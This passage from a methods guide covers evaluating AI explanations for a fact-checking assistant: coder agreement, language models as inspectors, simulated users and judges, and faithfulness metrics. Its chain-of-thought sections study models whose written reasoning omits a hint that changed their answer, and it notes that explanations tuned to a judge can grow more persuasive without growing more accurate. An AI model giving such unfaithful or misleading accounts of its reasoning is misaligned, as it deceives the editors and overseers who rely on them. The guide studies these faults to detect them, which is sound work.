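Think-aloud studies have a similar problem when researchers code what participants said. Suppose two coders separately decide whether the code "Doubts" applies to each of 100 segments from editors' transcripts.

| | Coder B applies the code | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A applies the code | 30 | 10 |
| Coder A does not | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 segments, so raw agreement is 0.80, but some of this would happen by chance. Each coder applies the code to 40% of the segments. If they chose those segments at random, both would apply the code to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of segments and neither would apply it to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52%.

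Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.58 moderate. An approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.42 to 0.75, but the true uncertainty is greater because segments from the same editor resemble each other. In an example from MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, a kappa of 0.73 has an interval of 0.47 to 0.99.

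Moderate agreement may be good enough for finding examples of doubt to discuss, but it is weak support for a claim about how often editors doubt. Both coders would report 40 doubts, so the totals alone wouldn't show that they disagree about 20 segments. If the claim depends on those segments, the team should tighten the code's definition and test it on new transcripts. Discussing the 20 cases until the coders agree produces a usable set of codes, but it doesn't raise the kappa for their original, separate coding.

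Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare codes. If both coders apply a code to two segments, neither applies it to 88, and each coder alone applies it to five others, raw agreement is 0.90 but kappa is only 0.23. A team should therefore report kappa for each code, along with the four counts. The team can't use kappa for lists of faults, because nobody can count the faults that both evaluators missed.

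### What to report

Replications are rare in research on explainable AI, according to a talk that Stumpf and colleagues include in their seminar report. A general standard for writing up usability findings does exist. Companies can use the Common Industry Format, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes, to report usability results to prospective buyers. A study of generated explanations needs some further details:

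| What to report | Example for the fact-checking assistant |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, settings, instructions and date, with every output saved |
| Choice of outputs | 12 right and 12 wrong answers, how the team selected them, and the answer key |
| People | Number, job, experience with the assistant and knowledge of the claims |
| Procedure | Exact instructions, time limits, and everything the researcher said during the tasks |
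| Faults | Who found each one, in which outputs, and the rule for merging entries |
| Decisions | Verdicts for each claim, with right and wrong answers separate |
| Coding | Definitions, the four counts and kappa for each code, and how the coders settled disagreements |

How far the results apply depends on who the participants were. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, argue that people can assess an explanation's quality objectively only for a particular group of readers. Five newspaper editors can't represent the public. Results for each claim also matter because claims differ in difficulty, and Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing items individually. An average of 83% correct over six claims could mean that the errors were spread across the claims, or that the Eastmere claim misled every editor and the other five misled none.

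Developers also need repairs they can carry out. *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable* examined 84 comments from 17 professional teams who had evaluated the hotel website. Only 14 contained recommendations that were both useful and usable, and vagueness was a common defect. The walkthrough's suggestion to replace the heading "Evidence 2" with the source's headline is specific enough for a developer to carry out and for another team to test.

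Saving the outputs matters more than it would for ordinary software, because the assistant may write a different explanation the next time it receives the Eastmere claim. A second team can use the saved text to check whether new evaluators see the same faults, and can then generate new explanations for the same claims to check whether the faults recur.

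## Using language models as evaluators or participants

Three inspectors can read 24 explanations in a little over an hour, but the fact-checking assistant may write thousands, and a language model could read all of them. Researchers have tried using models to inspect designs, stand in for users, and analyse what real users said. A team should decide separately whether to use a model for each task, because a model that can spot a badly labelled button may still be a poor substitute for an editor at the end of a shift.

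### Models as inspectors

In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura had four experienced inspectors and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, use Nielsen's ten heuristics to examine 16 screenshots of a prototype for assessing children in intensive care. The researchers then judged which reports described real faults and counted 127. The inspectors found 72 of these. The models together found 33 of those 72, plus 55 that the inspectors had missed.

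Each model found more faults than any single inspector, but also raised more false alarms. Many of the false alarms were guesses about things a screenshot can't show, such as whether the system gives feedback after an action. Gemini also reported that two buttons were different shades of green when they were the same shade.

*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) found that GPT-4 detected more faults in two mobile apps than five freelance experts combined. GPT-4o did worse than experts in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025). Given 20 screenshots of a website about mining that three experts had already inspected, it found only 14 of their 66 faults, along with 27 new ones.

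| Product and model | Faults found by anyone | Found by people | Found by the model | False alarms, people | False alarms, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital prototype, GPT-4o | 127 | 72 | 52 | 9 | 18 |
| Hospital prototype, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127 | 72 | 55 | 9 | 13 |
| Two mobile apps, GPT-4 | 246 | 147 | 184 | 9 | 95 |
| Mining website, GPT-4o | 93 | 66 | 41 | – | 27 |

The 95 false alarms arose partly because Zhong and colleagues told GPT-4 to identify at least two problems under each heuristic, so it had to report something even where nothing was wrong. Its lead over the experts disappeared for the most severe faults: it found nine of the 14, and they found ten. The overlap on the mining website may be even smaller than it looks, because Guerino and colleagues matched faults generously. For example, they paired "Difficulty accessing support or help directly" with the experts'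 complaint that nothing explained a percentage.

In all three studies, researchers decided what counted as a fault. *Does GenAI Make Usability Testing Obsolete* (2025) compared a tool that predicts problems in iPhone apps with traditional usability testing and expert review. Between 61% and 66% of the tool's predictions were valid, but it found only 35% to 38% of the problems.

These models examined screens. An explanation is mostly text, which may suit a language model better. But the worst fault in the Eastmere explanation can be found only by comparing it with a source elsewhere on the screen, and GPT-4 had trouble finding faults that involved more than one screenshot. On the mining website, GPT-4o reported nothing under the principle of helping people recognise and recover from errors, which matters most when an answer is wrong. This is weak evidence, because the experts reported only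 two faults under that principle. Newer models will probably do better, but a team would need to test that on its own explanations.

*Can AI Spot Problems with Apps' User Interface Design Better than Users?* (Hahne, 2026) describes a study at Louisiana State University in which 15 professional developers judged faults that GPT-4o had found in the code of 15 app screens and accepted about 82% of them. A detailed checklist made the model better at routine checks but worse at finding deeper problems, so a team could run the model once with its list of principles and once with a plain request.

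People should still rate the severity of the problems a model reports. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt and Luchs (2025) ran GPT-4o three times on each of 30 websites and found it fairly consistent about whether problems existed, but less consistent about how serious they were. Many of the reported problems may also be trivial. In *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*, ChatGPT raised 26 possible issues with a tool for planning radiotherapy. The developers considered nine worth acting on, all minor.

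### Models as users

*Enhancing Interface Design with AI* (Bisante, Datla and colleagues, 2024) describes CWGPT, a chat tool based on ChatGPT-4 that runs a kind of cognitive walkthrough for students and inexperienced designers. Given a task, it works out the steps, answers the standard walkthrough questions and suggests improvements. The researchers compared its analyses with their own walkthroughs of ten student web apps, asked five of the students to try it, and called the outcome promising.

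Anderson and colleagues later reported that experts agreed with 116 of the 128 issues CWGPT raised. They gave this as 93.6%, though 116 of 128 is 90.6%. Either figure would mean few false alarms, but neither measures how many problems the tool missed. Campos and colleagues note that CWGPT sometimes overlooked visual problems that people could easily see.

*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* tested whether models behave like users. A facilitator model sets a task, shows an evaluator model one screenshot at a time and intervenes if the evaluator keeps repeating the same steps. The evaluator lists the possible actions, rates how likely each is to help, picks one and gives a reason. Ten people did the same tasks while thinking aloud, five with a language-learning app and five with a travel-booking app.

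| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants or runs | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Distance from the best path (0 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The people identified ten places where a user might get stuck, and the 16 model runs identified three. People who were unsure tended to try several options to see what was there, and some misremembered where they had seen a feature, whereas the models always had a complete record of earlier screens. One participant looking for a lesson about food and drink saw two plausible options and said she wasn't sure what to do. The model identified the same two options and chose the likelier one without mentioning any difficulty. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, which told the model to weigh every option before acting.

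In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they went along. When GPT-4 flagged a screen, the odds that a person had reported trouble there were 5.5 to 7.5 times as high as when it didn't. For Gemini, they were 2.2 to 5.5 times as high. The predictions were much weaker when the models saw each screen without the steps that led to it. A team will therefore learn more by asking a model where people might get stuck than by watching where the model gets stuck.

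A simulated editor would have similar advantages over a real one. If the team gives it all the text on the Eastmere screen, it will process Evidence 2 whether or not an editor would have opened it. Hiding the evidence until the model opens it would be more realistic, but the model still wouldn't be tired or have 29 other claims to check. More capable models could make the problem worse, because a model that always reaches the right verdict can't show how editors make mistakes.

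Simulations may be better at finding usability problems than at imitating individual people. According to *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, an earlier tool, SimUser, identified 80% of the usability issues that people had found.

### Simulated thinking aloud

A model can also simulate a participant thinking aloud. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared simulated remarks with 630 real ones from ten students who were solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They prompted GPT-4.1 to play a novice student and produce the next remark. The prompt included only the student's previous remark in one condition, and added the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the software's feedback in the other.

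The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how close two remarks were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. The model's remarks scored only 0.16 against what the students said next, or 0.19 with the extra context. They were also too coherent, resembling the context they followed more than the students' remarks did, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more. The model's remarks were much longer too. When a student said only "Two atoms", the model followed with a worked solution to the whole problem.

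GPT-4.1 also estimated each student's chance of getting the next step right. Students succeeded about 36% of the time, but the model's average estimate was 69%, or 83% with the extra context. With yes-or-no answers, it overestimated by only 6 percentage points, or 20 with the extra context. But it could hardly distinguish the steps students got right from those they got wrong. Given one of each, it would rate the right one higher 53% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

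A smaller model, WizardLM-2, had the same faults. Borchers and colleagues suggest that the models learned from polished expert solutions, which leave out hesitation and half-understood ideas. The prompts were deliberately simple, so better instructions might help, as might training on real transcripts. The data came from ten students in one subject.

This is a serious fault in a think-aloud study, because the team is looking for hesitation and half-understood ideas. The editor in the Eastmere transcript remarked that a lease doesn't prove the library stayed open, then settled her doubt with a guess based on her own town. A simulated editor might well take the coherent next step and open Evidence 2, and the team would conclude that the design worked where it had failed a real reader. Describing the newsroom in more detail might not help, since extra context made GPT-4.1 more coherent and more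 overconfident.

Simulated transcripts are safer for rehearsal. A team can try out its coding form on them, for example, as long as it keeps them out of the results.

### Models that analyse what people said

A language model can analyse sessions with real participants instead of simulating their confusion. In the Game of 24 study, Wurgaft and colleagues used one model to transcribe the players' speech and another to turn each transcript into a diagram of the arithmetic steps the player had considered. A program checked each diagram for impossible steps and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times.

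To check the results, two of the researchers diagrammed 50 randomly chosen attempts by hand. They measured disagreement by counting the changes needed to turn one diagram into another. All seven models agreed with the researchers significantly less than the researchers agreed with each other, though the best models came fairly close. Each researcher spent about eight and a quarter hours on the 50 diagrams. At that rate, one person would have needed 816 hours to diagram all 4,947 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagrammed them all in under two hours for $74.

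Transcription can also introduce errors. The software tended to turn silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you", so a team should check the transcript of quiet stretches against the recording.

Finding out why someone had trouble is harder than transcribing what they said. In *Standardizing the Evaluation of Usability Test Results*, Kuang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 screenshots and transcripts from 15 think-aloud videos. Twelve professionals analysed the same videos, sometimes with the model's suggestions. Twelve experts then rated 75 of the resulting problem descriptions without being told which came from the model.

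When prompted to act as an experienced evaluator, GPT-4 described problems about as accurately as people did, but people were better at identifying the causes. People who had reviewed the model's suggestions wrote the best descriptions on every criterion. However, the ratings covered only problems that the professionals had reported both with and without the model's help, so they don't show how many problems the model missed.

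A model may also make different mistakes from a human coder. In *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026), a model found most of the app reviews about usability, but it was more permissive than the human raters and made errors in unexpected places. For editors' transcripts, the team should therefore check which segments the model got wrong, as well as the overall agreement.

### When a model judges a model's explanation

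A model used to inspect the assistant's explanations may have been trained on much of the same text as the assistant, or may even be the same model, so it could miss the same errors. If the assistant rejected the Eastmere claim because it inferred from a renewed lease that the library was open, a similar model may draw the same inference and approve the explanation.

Using a model from another developer should help somewhat. In the follow-up to the walkthrough study, two runs of the same model agreed on which screens were confusing with an average kappa of about 0.6, but GPT-4 and Gemini agreed at only 0.46. The two models that inspected the hospital prototype shared only 18 of the faults they found, and each found many that the other missed. Two models can still make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is sound.

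Model judges may also favour fluent writing. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* notes that capable models agree substantially with people on general text, but warns that they may have systematic biases and that their validity in medicine is uncertain. People can favour fluent writing too. Kuang and colleagues' experts rated the model's language clearer than the professionals', even though the professionals explained causes better.

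Agreement with human ratings is a poor test of a language model judge. In Palod and colleagues' exam study, the explanations that people most often rated helpful also led them to accept the most wrong answers. A judge that reproduced those ratings perfectly would give the most misleading design the highest rating. Developers who kept rewriting explanations to raise the judge's scores could make them more persuasive without making them more accurate.

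Asking the judge narrow questions is safer than asking for an overall score. The team can supply the evidence and have the judge copy out the passage that supports each statement in the explanation, or report that there is none. People can check the copied passages quickly. For the rewritten Eastmere explanation, the judge should report that no passage says the closure was temporary. The team can also ask the judge for the strongest evidence against the answer before showing it the explanation, so that the explanation can't influence its choice of evidence. But like a human inspector, the judge can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful.

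### Screening thousands of outputs

Even a mediocre model judge can save people a lot of reading. Suppose the assistant has written 3,000 explanations, and 30 of them (1%) contain an invented detail. A random sample of 24 would have a 21% chance of including at least one of these. Suppose also that a model catches 70% of the faulty explanations and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 21 faulty explanations and about 149 sound ones, so only one flag in eight will be correct. But at three minutes per explanation, people can check all 170 flagged ones in eight and a half hours, while reading all 3,000 would take 150 hours.

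Screening is also useful before sessions with editors. If a model flags "attribution score" as an obscure label, the team can replace it first and use the sessions for problems that only readers can reveal.

Human inspectors should probably work through their own sample before they see the model's list. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports a negative effect when people inspected software requirements with a language model's help, although the professionals in Kuang and colleagues' study wrote better descriptions with the model's suggestions. Inspectors who work separately first are also less likely to miss the faults that people are good at finding. On the hospital prototype, the four inspectors and Gemini together found 107 of the 127 faults, far more than either found alone.

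### Checking the tool against people

When people check a small sample of a language model's judgments, the sample should include outputs the model passed as well as those it flagged. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) used three models to decide which of 2,652 reports from software users described a visual accessibility problem. The researchers checked 100 reports by hand: 50 that all three models had accepted, 25 that all three had rejected and 25 on which they disagreed.

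This kind of sample is good for estimating false alarms but not how many rare faults the tool missed. In the screening example, nine faulty explanations are hidden among the 2,830 that the model passed. If people read 100 of the passed explanations and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share with faults is still 3%, which is more than 80 of the 2,830.

The team can better estimate the share of faults the tool detects by planting some. It might take 40 sound explanations, insert an invented detail into each, and mix them with unaltered ones. If the tool catches 28 of the 40, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. The rate for natural faults may be lower if planted ones are more obvious, so the test set should also include faults that people have found in actual outputs.

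Two people should code the same transcript segments without seeing the model's codes, as Wurgaft and colleagues did. If the two people often disagree, the team should revise the definitions before judging the model. If they agree with each other much more than with the model, people should do the coding for that category. The team should repeat the check whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the kind of explanation.

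Human participants also have to do the work themselves. Kuang and colleagues discarded five of the 48 responses to a survey of professionals because they appeared to be AI-generated. Those five averaged 67 words per open-ended answer and took under two minutes, while the valid responses averaged 14 words and took nearly seven minutes. A team that collects human judgements online should look for similar signs, because otherwise it may be checking one model against another.

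## Comparing the findings with automatic metrics

Automatic metrics score explanations without asking people. Many of them change the text and run the assistant again. This is necessary to find out whether the lease led the assistant to answer "False", because neither an editor nor a language model can tell from the sentence about the lease. Other metrics compare an explanation with one that a person produced.

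### Removing the highlighted words

The standard faithfulness metrics for highlights are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its answer when it reads the full input x, and let r be the highlighted words. Both metrics compare p(x) with the probability of the same answer after a change to the input:

- Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- Sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

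If the highlighted words produced the answer, removing them should greatly reduce the model's confidence, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same, so sufficiency should be close to zero. The name "sufficiency" is misleading because a high score means the words are not sufficient.

Suppose the assistant highlights "lease renewed in March 2025" in the Eastmere case and gives "False" a probability of 0.62 on the full input, 0.58 without those words and 0.35 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04, and sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27. Removing the highlighted words barely lowers the probability, so they had little effect on the answer, but readers who find them convincing could not have discovered this from the screen.

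A baseline makes the result easier to interpret. If deleting five random words lowers the probability by 0.05 on average, the highlight is no better than a random choice. The team can then look for the real cause, for example by deleting "last" from the claim. If the probability of "False" falls to 0.29, that word has a comprehensiveness of 0.33. But deleting "last" also changes the claim's meaning, so the team should try a substitute such as "only remaining" before attributing the drop to the word itself.

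The usual plausibility metric for highlights compares them with words that people marked. Suppose annotators mark "renewed its lease in March 2025" as the best support for "False". The assistant highlighted five of these six words and no others, so precision is 5/5 and recall is 5/6. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 5 / (5 + 6) ≈ 0.91. The highlight therefore scores very well on plausibility, even though it scores very badly on faithfulness.

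Deleting words leaves broken text unlike the model's usual input, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing highlight methods, uses "soft" versions of both metrics, which disturb the words only partly instead of deleting them.

One study tested eight explanation methods on film reviews, and the best method depended on the faithfulness metric. Saliency, a simple method based on the model's sensitivity to each word, came first on both soft metrics but last on a metric that drops the top-scoring words and measures how quickly the model's performance declines. The paper's text describes DeepLIFT as the most faithful method, particularly on the soft metrics, but its results table ranks DeepLIFT seventh and sixth on those and first only on the dropping metric. SHAP matched the human annotations best but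 was last or second to last on three of the four faithfulness metrics. A team that chose a method by how well its highlights matched human annotations could easily pick one that reveals little about the model.

### Scoring written explanations

Researchers often score a written explanation by its similarity to a human-written reference. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. BERTScore also matches words with similar meanings, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), for example, reports similarity scores as a sign of how plausible its explanations would seem to users.

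Counting shared words can badly misjudge an explanation when a single word reverses the meaning. Suppose the reference for the Eastmere claim is "The claim is true, because Evidence 2 reports that the library closed in October 2025." The assistant wrote, "The claim is false, because Evidence 1 shows a lease renewal in March 2025." Seven of its 14 words (50%) also appear in the reference. A much better explanation would be "Don't rely on the lease: a later report says the branch shut that autumn." Only three of its 14 words (21%) appear in the reference. BLEU also counts longer phrases, but the assistant's sentence would still score higher because it begins with "The claim is", as the reference does.

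Similarity to a reference doesn't measure faithfulness, since the person who wrote the reference knew nothing about the model. A different test alters the input. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version in which the researcher inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

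For the Eastmere claim, the researcher might change "renewed" to "quietly renewed" in Evidence 1. If the assistant changed its answer to "True" and its explanation didn't mention "quietly", the explanation would fail the test. Most insertions won't change the answer, and the researcher learns nothing from those. An explanation could also pass just by copying out the whole input, since it would then always mention the inserted word.

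### Testing a chain of thought

Researchers can also test whether a chain of thought mentions something they know affected the answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as "A journalism professor thinks this claim is true." If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. Suppose the hint changes the assistant's answer to 50 of 200 claims, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 50. The acknowledgement rate is 30%. The other 150 claims are left out because the hint had no visible effect on those answers.

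The rate at which explanations mention a hint depends on what counts as a mention. If the hint is a professor's opinion, an explanation that says "Some experts believe the claim" may or may not be referring to the professor. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves hint tests out of its comparison of metrics for this reason.

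*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another doubt, that a chain omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The researchers generated 128 chains for each question and estimated how often at least one of k chains would be faithful. With a hint from a professor, the rate rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one small model, Gemma-3-4B, while the other two models stayed below 0.5.

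Part of such a rise comes simply from sampling more chains. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The researchers reply that the rate does carry information about the model, because it grew at different speeds for different hints. But an editor sees only one chain, and if it leaves out the professor, it doesn't help her that another would have mentioned the hint.

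Other tests damage the reasoning itself or examine what it depends on. Sun and colleagues compared six, and measured how long each took per item on a high-end graphics processor:

| Test | What the researcher does | Sign of a faithful chain | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts off a third of the chain | The original answer becomes less likely | 0.04 seconds |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the chain with dots | The original answer becomes less likely | 0.04 seconds |
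| Adding a mistake | Replaces a word with its opposite | The original answer becomes less likely | 3.9 seconds |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain without changing its meaning | The answer stays the same | 5.4 seconds |
| CC-SHAP | Compares how much each input word influenced the chain and the answer | The influences are similar | 5 minutes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget what one step says, then repeats this for each step | The answer changes | 20 minutes |

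To test how a mistake in the Eastmere chain affects the answer, a researcher could change "A library with a new lease stays open" to "A library with a new lease closes". If the probability of "False" falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, the score is 0.02, which suggests that the step had little influence on the answer. In the unlearning test, the score is the share of steps whose removal from the model's knowledge changes the answer. If removing one of four steps changes it, the score is 0.25.

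A low score on the first three tests doesn't prove that the chain misrepresented how the model reached its answer. The question may be easy enough for the model to recover from a damaged chain, just as a person can get the right total after someone smudges part of the calculation.

### How far the faithfulness metrics agree

If these metrics all measured the same thing, improving a model on one should improve it on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this on three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) with two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought and used one metric to pick the most and least faithful. They then trained the model to write chains like the most faithful one and, in some runs, to avoid chains like the least faithful. After training, they scored the model on every metric. CC-SHAP was too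 slow to use as a training target, so they used it only for scoring.

Among the four tests that cut, replace, corrupt or reword the chain, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons for the science questions (63%) and 51 of 72 for the logic questions (71%). If the metrics were unrelated, rises and falls would probably be about equally common, so the tests are related, but not strongly. The counts include even very small rises, and the average improvement across all metrics was 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the kind of training.

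Improving one metric sometimes worsened another. Training the Qwen model on science questions to improve early answering raised its score on that test by 0.055 in one run, but its score for adding a mistake fell from 0.13 to 0.06. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to changes in its reasoning may also react to harmless rewording.

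Training on the unlearning test gave the most consistent results. It raised the other scores in 24 of 30 cases for science and 23 of 25 for logic, so the researchers recommend the test as the better training target. They excluded one model's results from the logic count because that model did exceptionally badly after one kind of training.

Agreement between metrics would not show that any of them is right. As Sun points out in the thesis that includes this work, there is no gold standard, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. People can't provide one either, because they can't see how billions of parameters produce an answer.

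### Whether the metrics can spot an unfaithful explanation

Zaman and Srivastava worked around the lack of a gold standard by editing the information encoded in a model. For example, one model is edited to encode that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first.

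The researchers made many such pairs and calculated each metric's diagnosticity, which is the share of pairs where it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for chains of thought in the fact-checking task, where the edits worked best:

| Metric | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 |
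| Adding a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The filler test was the best of the five for one model and the worst for the other. No metric beat guessing for both models on all four tasks, and none did so significantly on multi-step reasoning questions. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, with significant results in five of eight measurements. But a team that used a metric with a diagnosticity of 0.56 to choose between two explanations would pick the unfaithful one 44% of the time. Larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement on the four metrics tested.

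The word-insertion test did worst, with a diagnosticity of 0.000 in every case. This is much lower than guessing would score, mainly because the researchers counted ties as failures. The test gives only a pass or a fail, so two explanations often tie. Zaman and Srivastava found that graded versions of other metrics did far better than pass-or-fail versions. Early answering, for example, rose from 0.03 to 0.75 on fact-checking, and much of that gain must come from avoiding ties.

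In a task about analogies between capitals and countries, fewer than half of the pairs also passed a check that the edit had worked, so a low score there may be due to the edit. The researchers constructed most of the explanations themselves instead of using the model's own. Even so, a metric that works for one model and fails for another on the cleanest task is a weak basis for approving an explanation. The study didn't cover comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which are metrics for highlights.

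### Metric scores and people's ratings

Several studies have compared similarity scores with human ratings of the same explanations. *e-ViL* (2021) covers explanations of answers about images. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) covers explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) covers explanations of why a post is hateful. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the score ranks explanations exactly as people do, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

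| Study | Highest correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| *e-ViL* | 0.29, across 3,566 explanations |
| Clinciu and colleagues | 0.39, averaged over several scenarios |
| *Chain of Explanation* | 0.50 for how informative the explanation is, 0.41 for how clear |

BERTScore and BLEURT generally correlated better with people's ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did, presumably because there are many ways to word a good explanation. In one of the image datasets, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore tracked people's votes on grammar well, but not their votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

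In Clinciu and colleagues' data, people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82. Schuff and colleagues contrast this with 0.39 for the best automatic metric. The comparison makes the metric look a little worse than it is, because someone who likes an explanation will probably rate it highly on both clarity and informativeness. The 0.82 doesn't measure how well one person's ratings predict another's.

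Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer questions using Wikipedia and point to the sentences that support the answer. They took ten systems from a public leaderboard and made five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Each of 75 crowd workers judged 25 answers from a single system. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the workers' ratings were below 0.5. The automatic scores for answers did correlate with ratings of correctness, so careless raters are unlikely to fully explain the weak results on explanations.

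The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also weakened over time, from moderately positive among the earlier systems to lower or even negative among later ones. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Their explanation is plausible, but with ten real systems spread over the period and five raters for each, a few unusual systems could have produced the trend.

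Newer studies replace the formula with a language model that rates the explanations. *Acorn* (2024) has ratings for 3,500 explanations. The best model's correlations with the majority human rating averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.53 to 0.95 depending on the quality rated. These correlations are far higher than those of the older scores. But when a model replaced one of the human raters, agreement among the raters fell more often than it held steady.

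*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its model judges' ratings had correlations of at most about 0.5 with the results of a user study, and none was significant. The published p-values imply only about 12 data points, so the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.8. The judges also disagreed among themselves. Two gave very similar trustworthiness ratings (a correlation of 0.86), while a third agreed with neither.

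All these studies use ratings as the standard, so a perfect correlation would mean only that a metric measures plausibility well. In the food experiments and the exam study, people's opinions of explanations poorly predicted the quality of their decisions.

### Metrics based on prediction

A prediction task gives a more useful standard, and researchers can automate it. The score, called simulatability, is a person's accuracy at predicting the model's answers with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it. For Hong and Roth's volunteers, it was 2 percentage points. In the automatic version, a second language model makes the predictions. *ConSim* (2025) used this approach to compare ways of explaining a text classifier through the concepts it detects. Three of them significantly improved the predictions.

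However, the second model may not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that explanations can leave the model's predictions unchanged because it relies on prior knowledge of the task. A model that predicts the fact-checking assistant's verdicts could do quite well by assessing the claims itself. An explanation would then score near zero even if it would have helped an editor. One remedy is to give the possible answers meaningless names, so that the second model has to learn from the explanations what each name stands for.

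*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on average, the explanations of every model it tested significantly improved predictions of that model's behaviour. But on moral dilemmas, explanations from Gemma-3-12B made predictions worse, with a normalised score of −30% (95% confidence interval −45% to −17%). An overall score for the assistant could similarly hide a weakness with one kind of claim.

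### What each kind of evaluation leaves out

Heuristic evaluation, cognitive walkthrough and think-aloud cannot test faithfulness. Metrics can, though imperfectly, and they can also cover far more outputs. A computer can run the early-answering test on 3,000 chains of thought in about two minutes, at 0.04 seconds each, while one person would need 150 hours to read them. But some metrics are slower than reading. The unlearning test takes 20 minutes per chain, so all 3,000 would take 1,000 hours. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which a newsroom that rents its assistant from another company won't have.

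A team can easily repeat a metric if it has saved the outputs and the model version, whereas two groups of evaluators tend to find different faults. Sokol and Vogt (2024) add in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that researchers can easily compute another metric later, but cannot easily rerun a user study with a changed design. They recommend using mainly algorithms to check the method that generates an explanation, and using people to check how the explanation is presented.

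Many faithfulness metrics only work when there is a fixed set of answers. Metrics based on whether the answer changes work for "True" or "False" answers, but it is harder to say what counts as a change in a summary or a letter of advice.

No automatic metric measures whether anyone reads the explanation, understands it or makes a better decision because of it. The lease highlight could have excellent scores, such as a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.02, and still lead editors to mark a true claim as false. The scores would be the same whether the explanation was at the top of the screen or in a panel that nobody opened. Warren and colleagues needed three pre-test sessions to notice that participants were ignoring the explanations.

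### An order of work

Because metrics are quick to repeat and people's time is scarce, it makes sense to run the metrics first. For the fact-checking assistant, a team could work in this order:

1. **Faithfulness checks.** The team runs the assistant on several hundred claims with known answers. It computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency with random words as a baseline, and at least two tests of the chain of thought. It also rewords some claims, for example by changing "closed" to "shut", to see whether the explanations stay the same.
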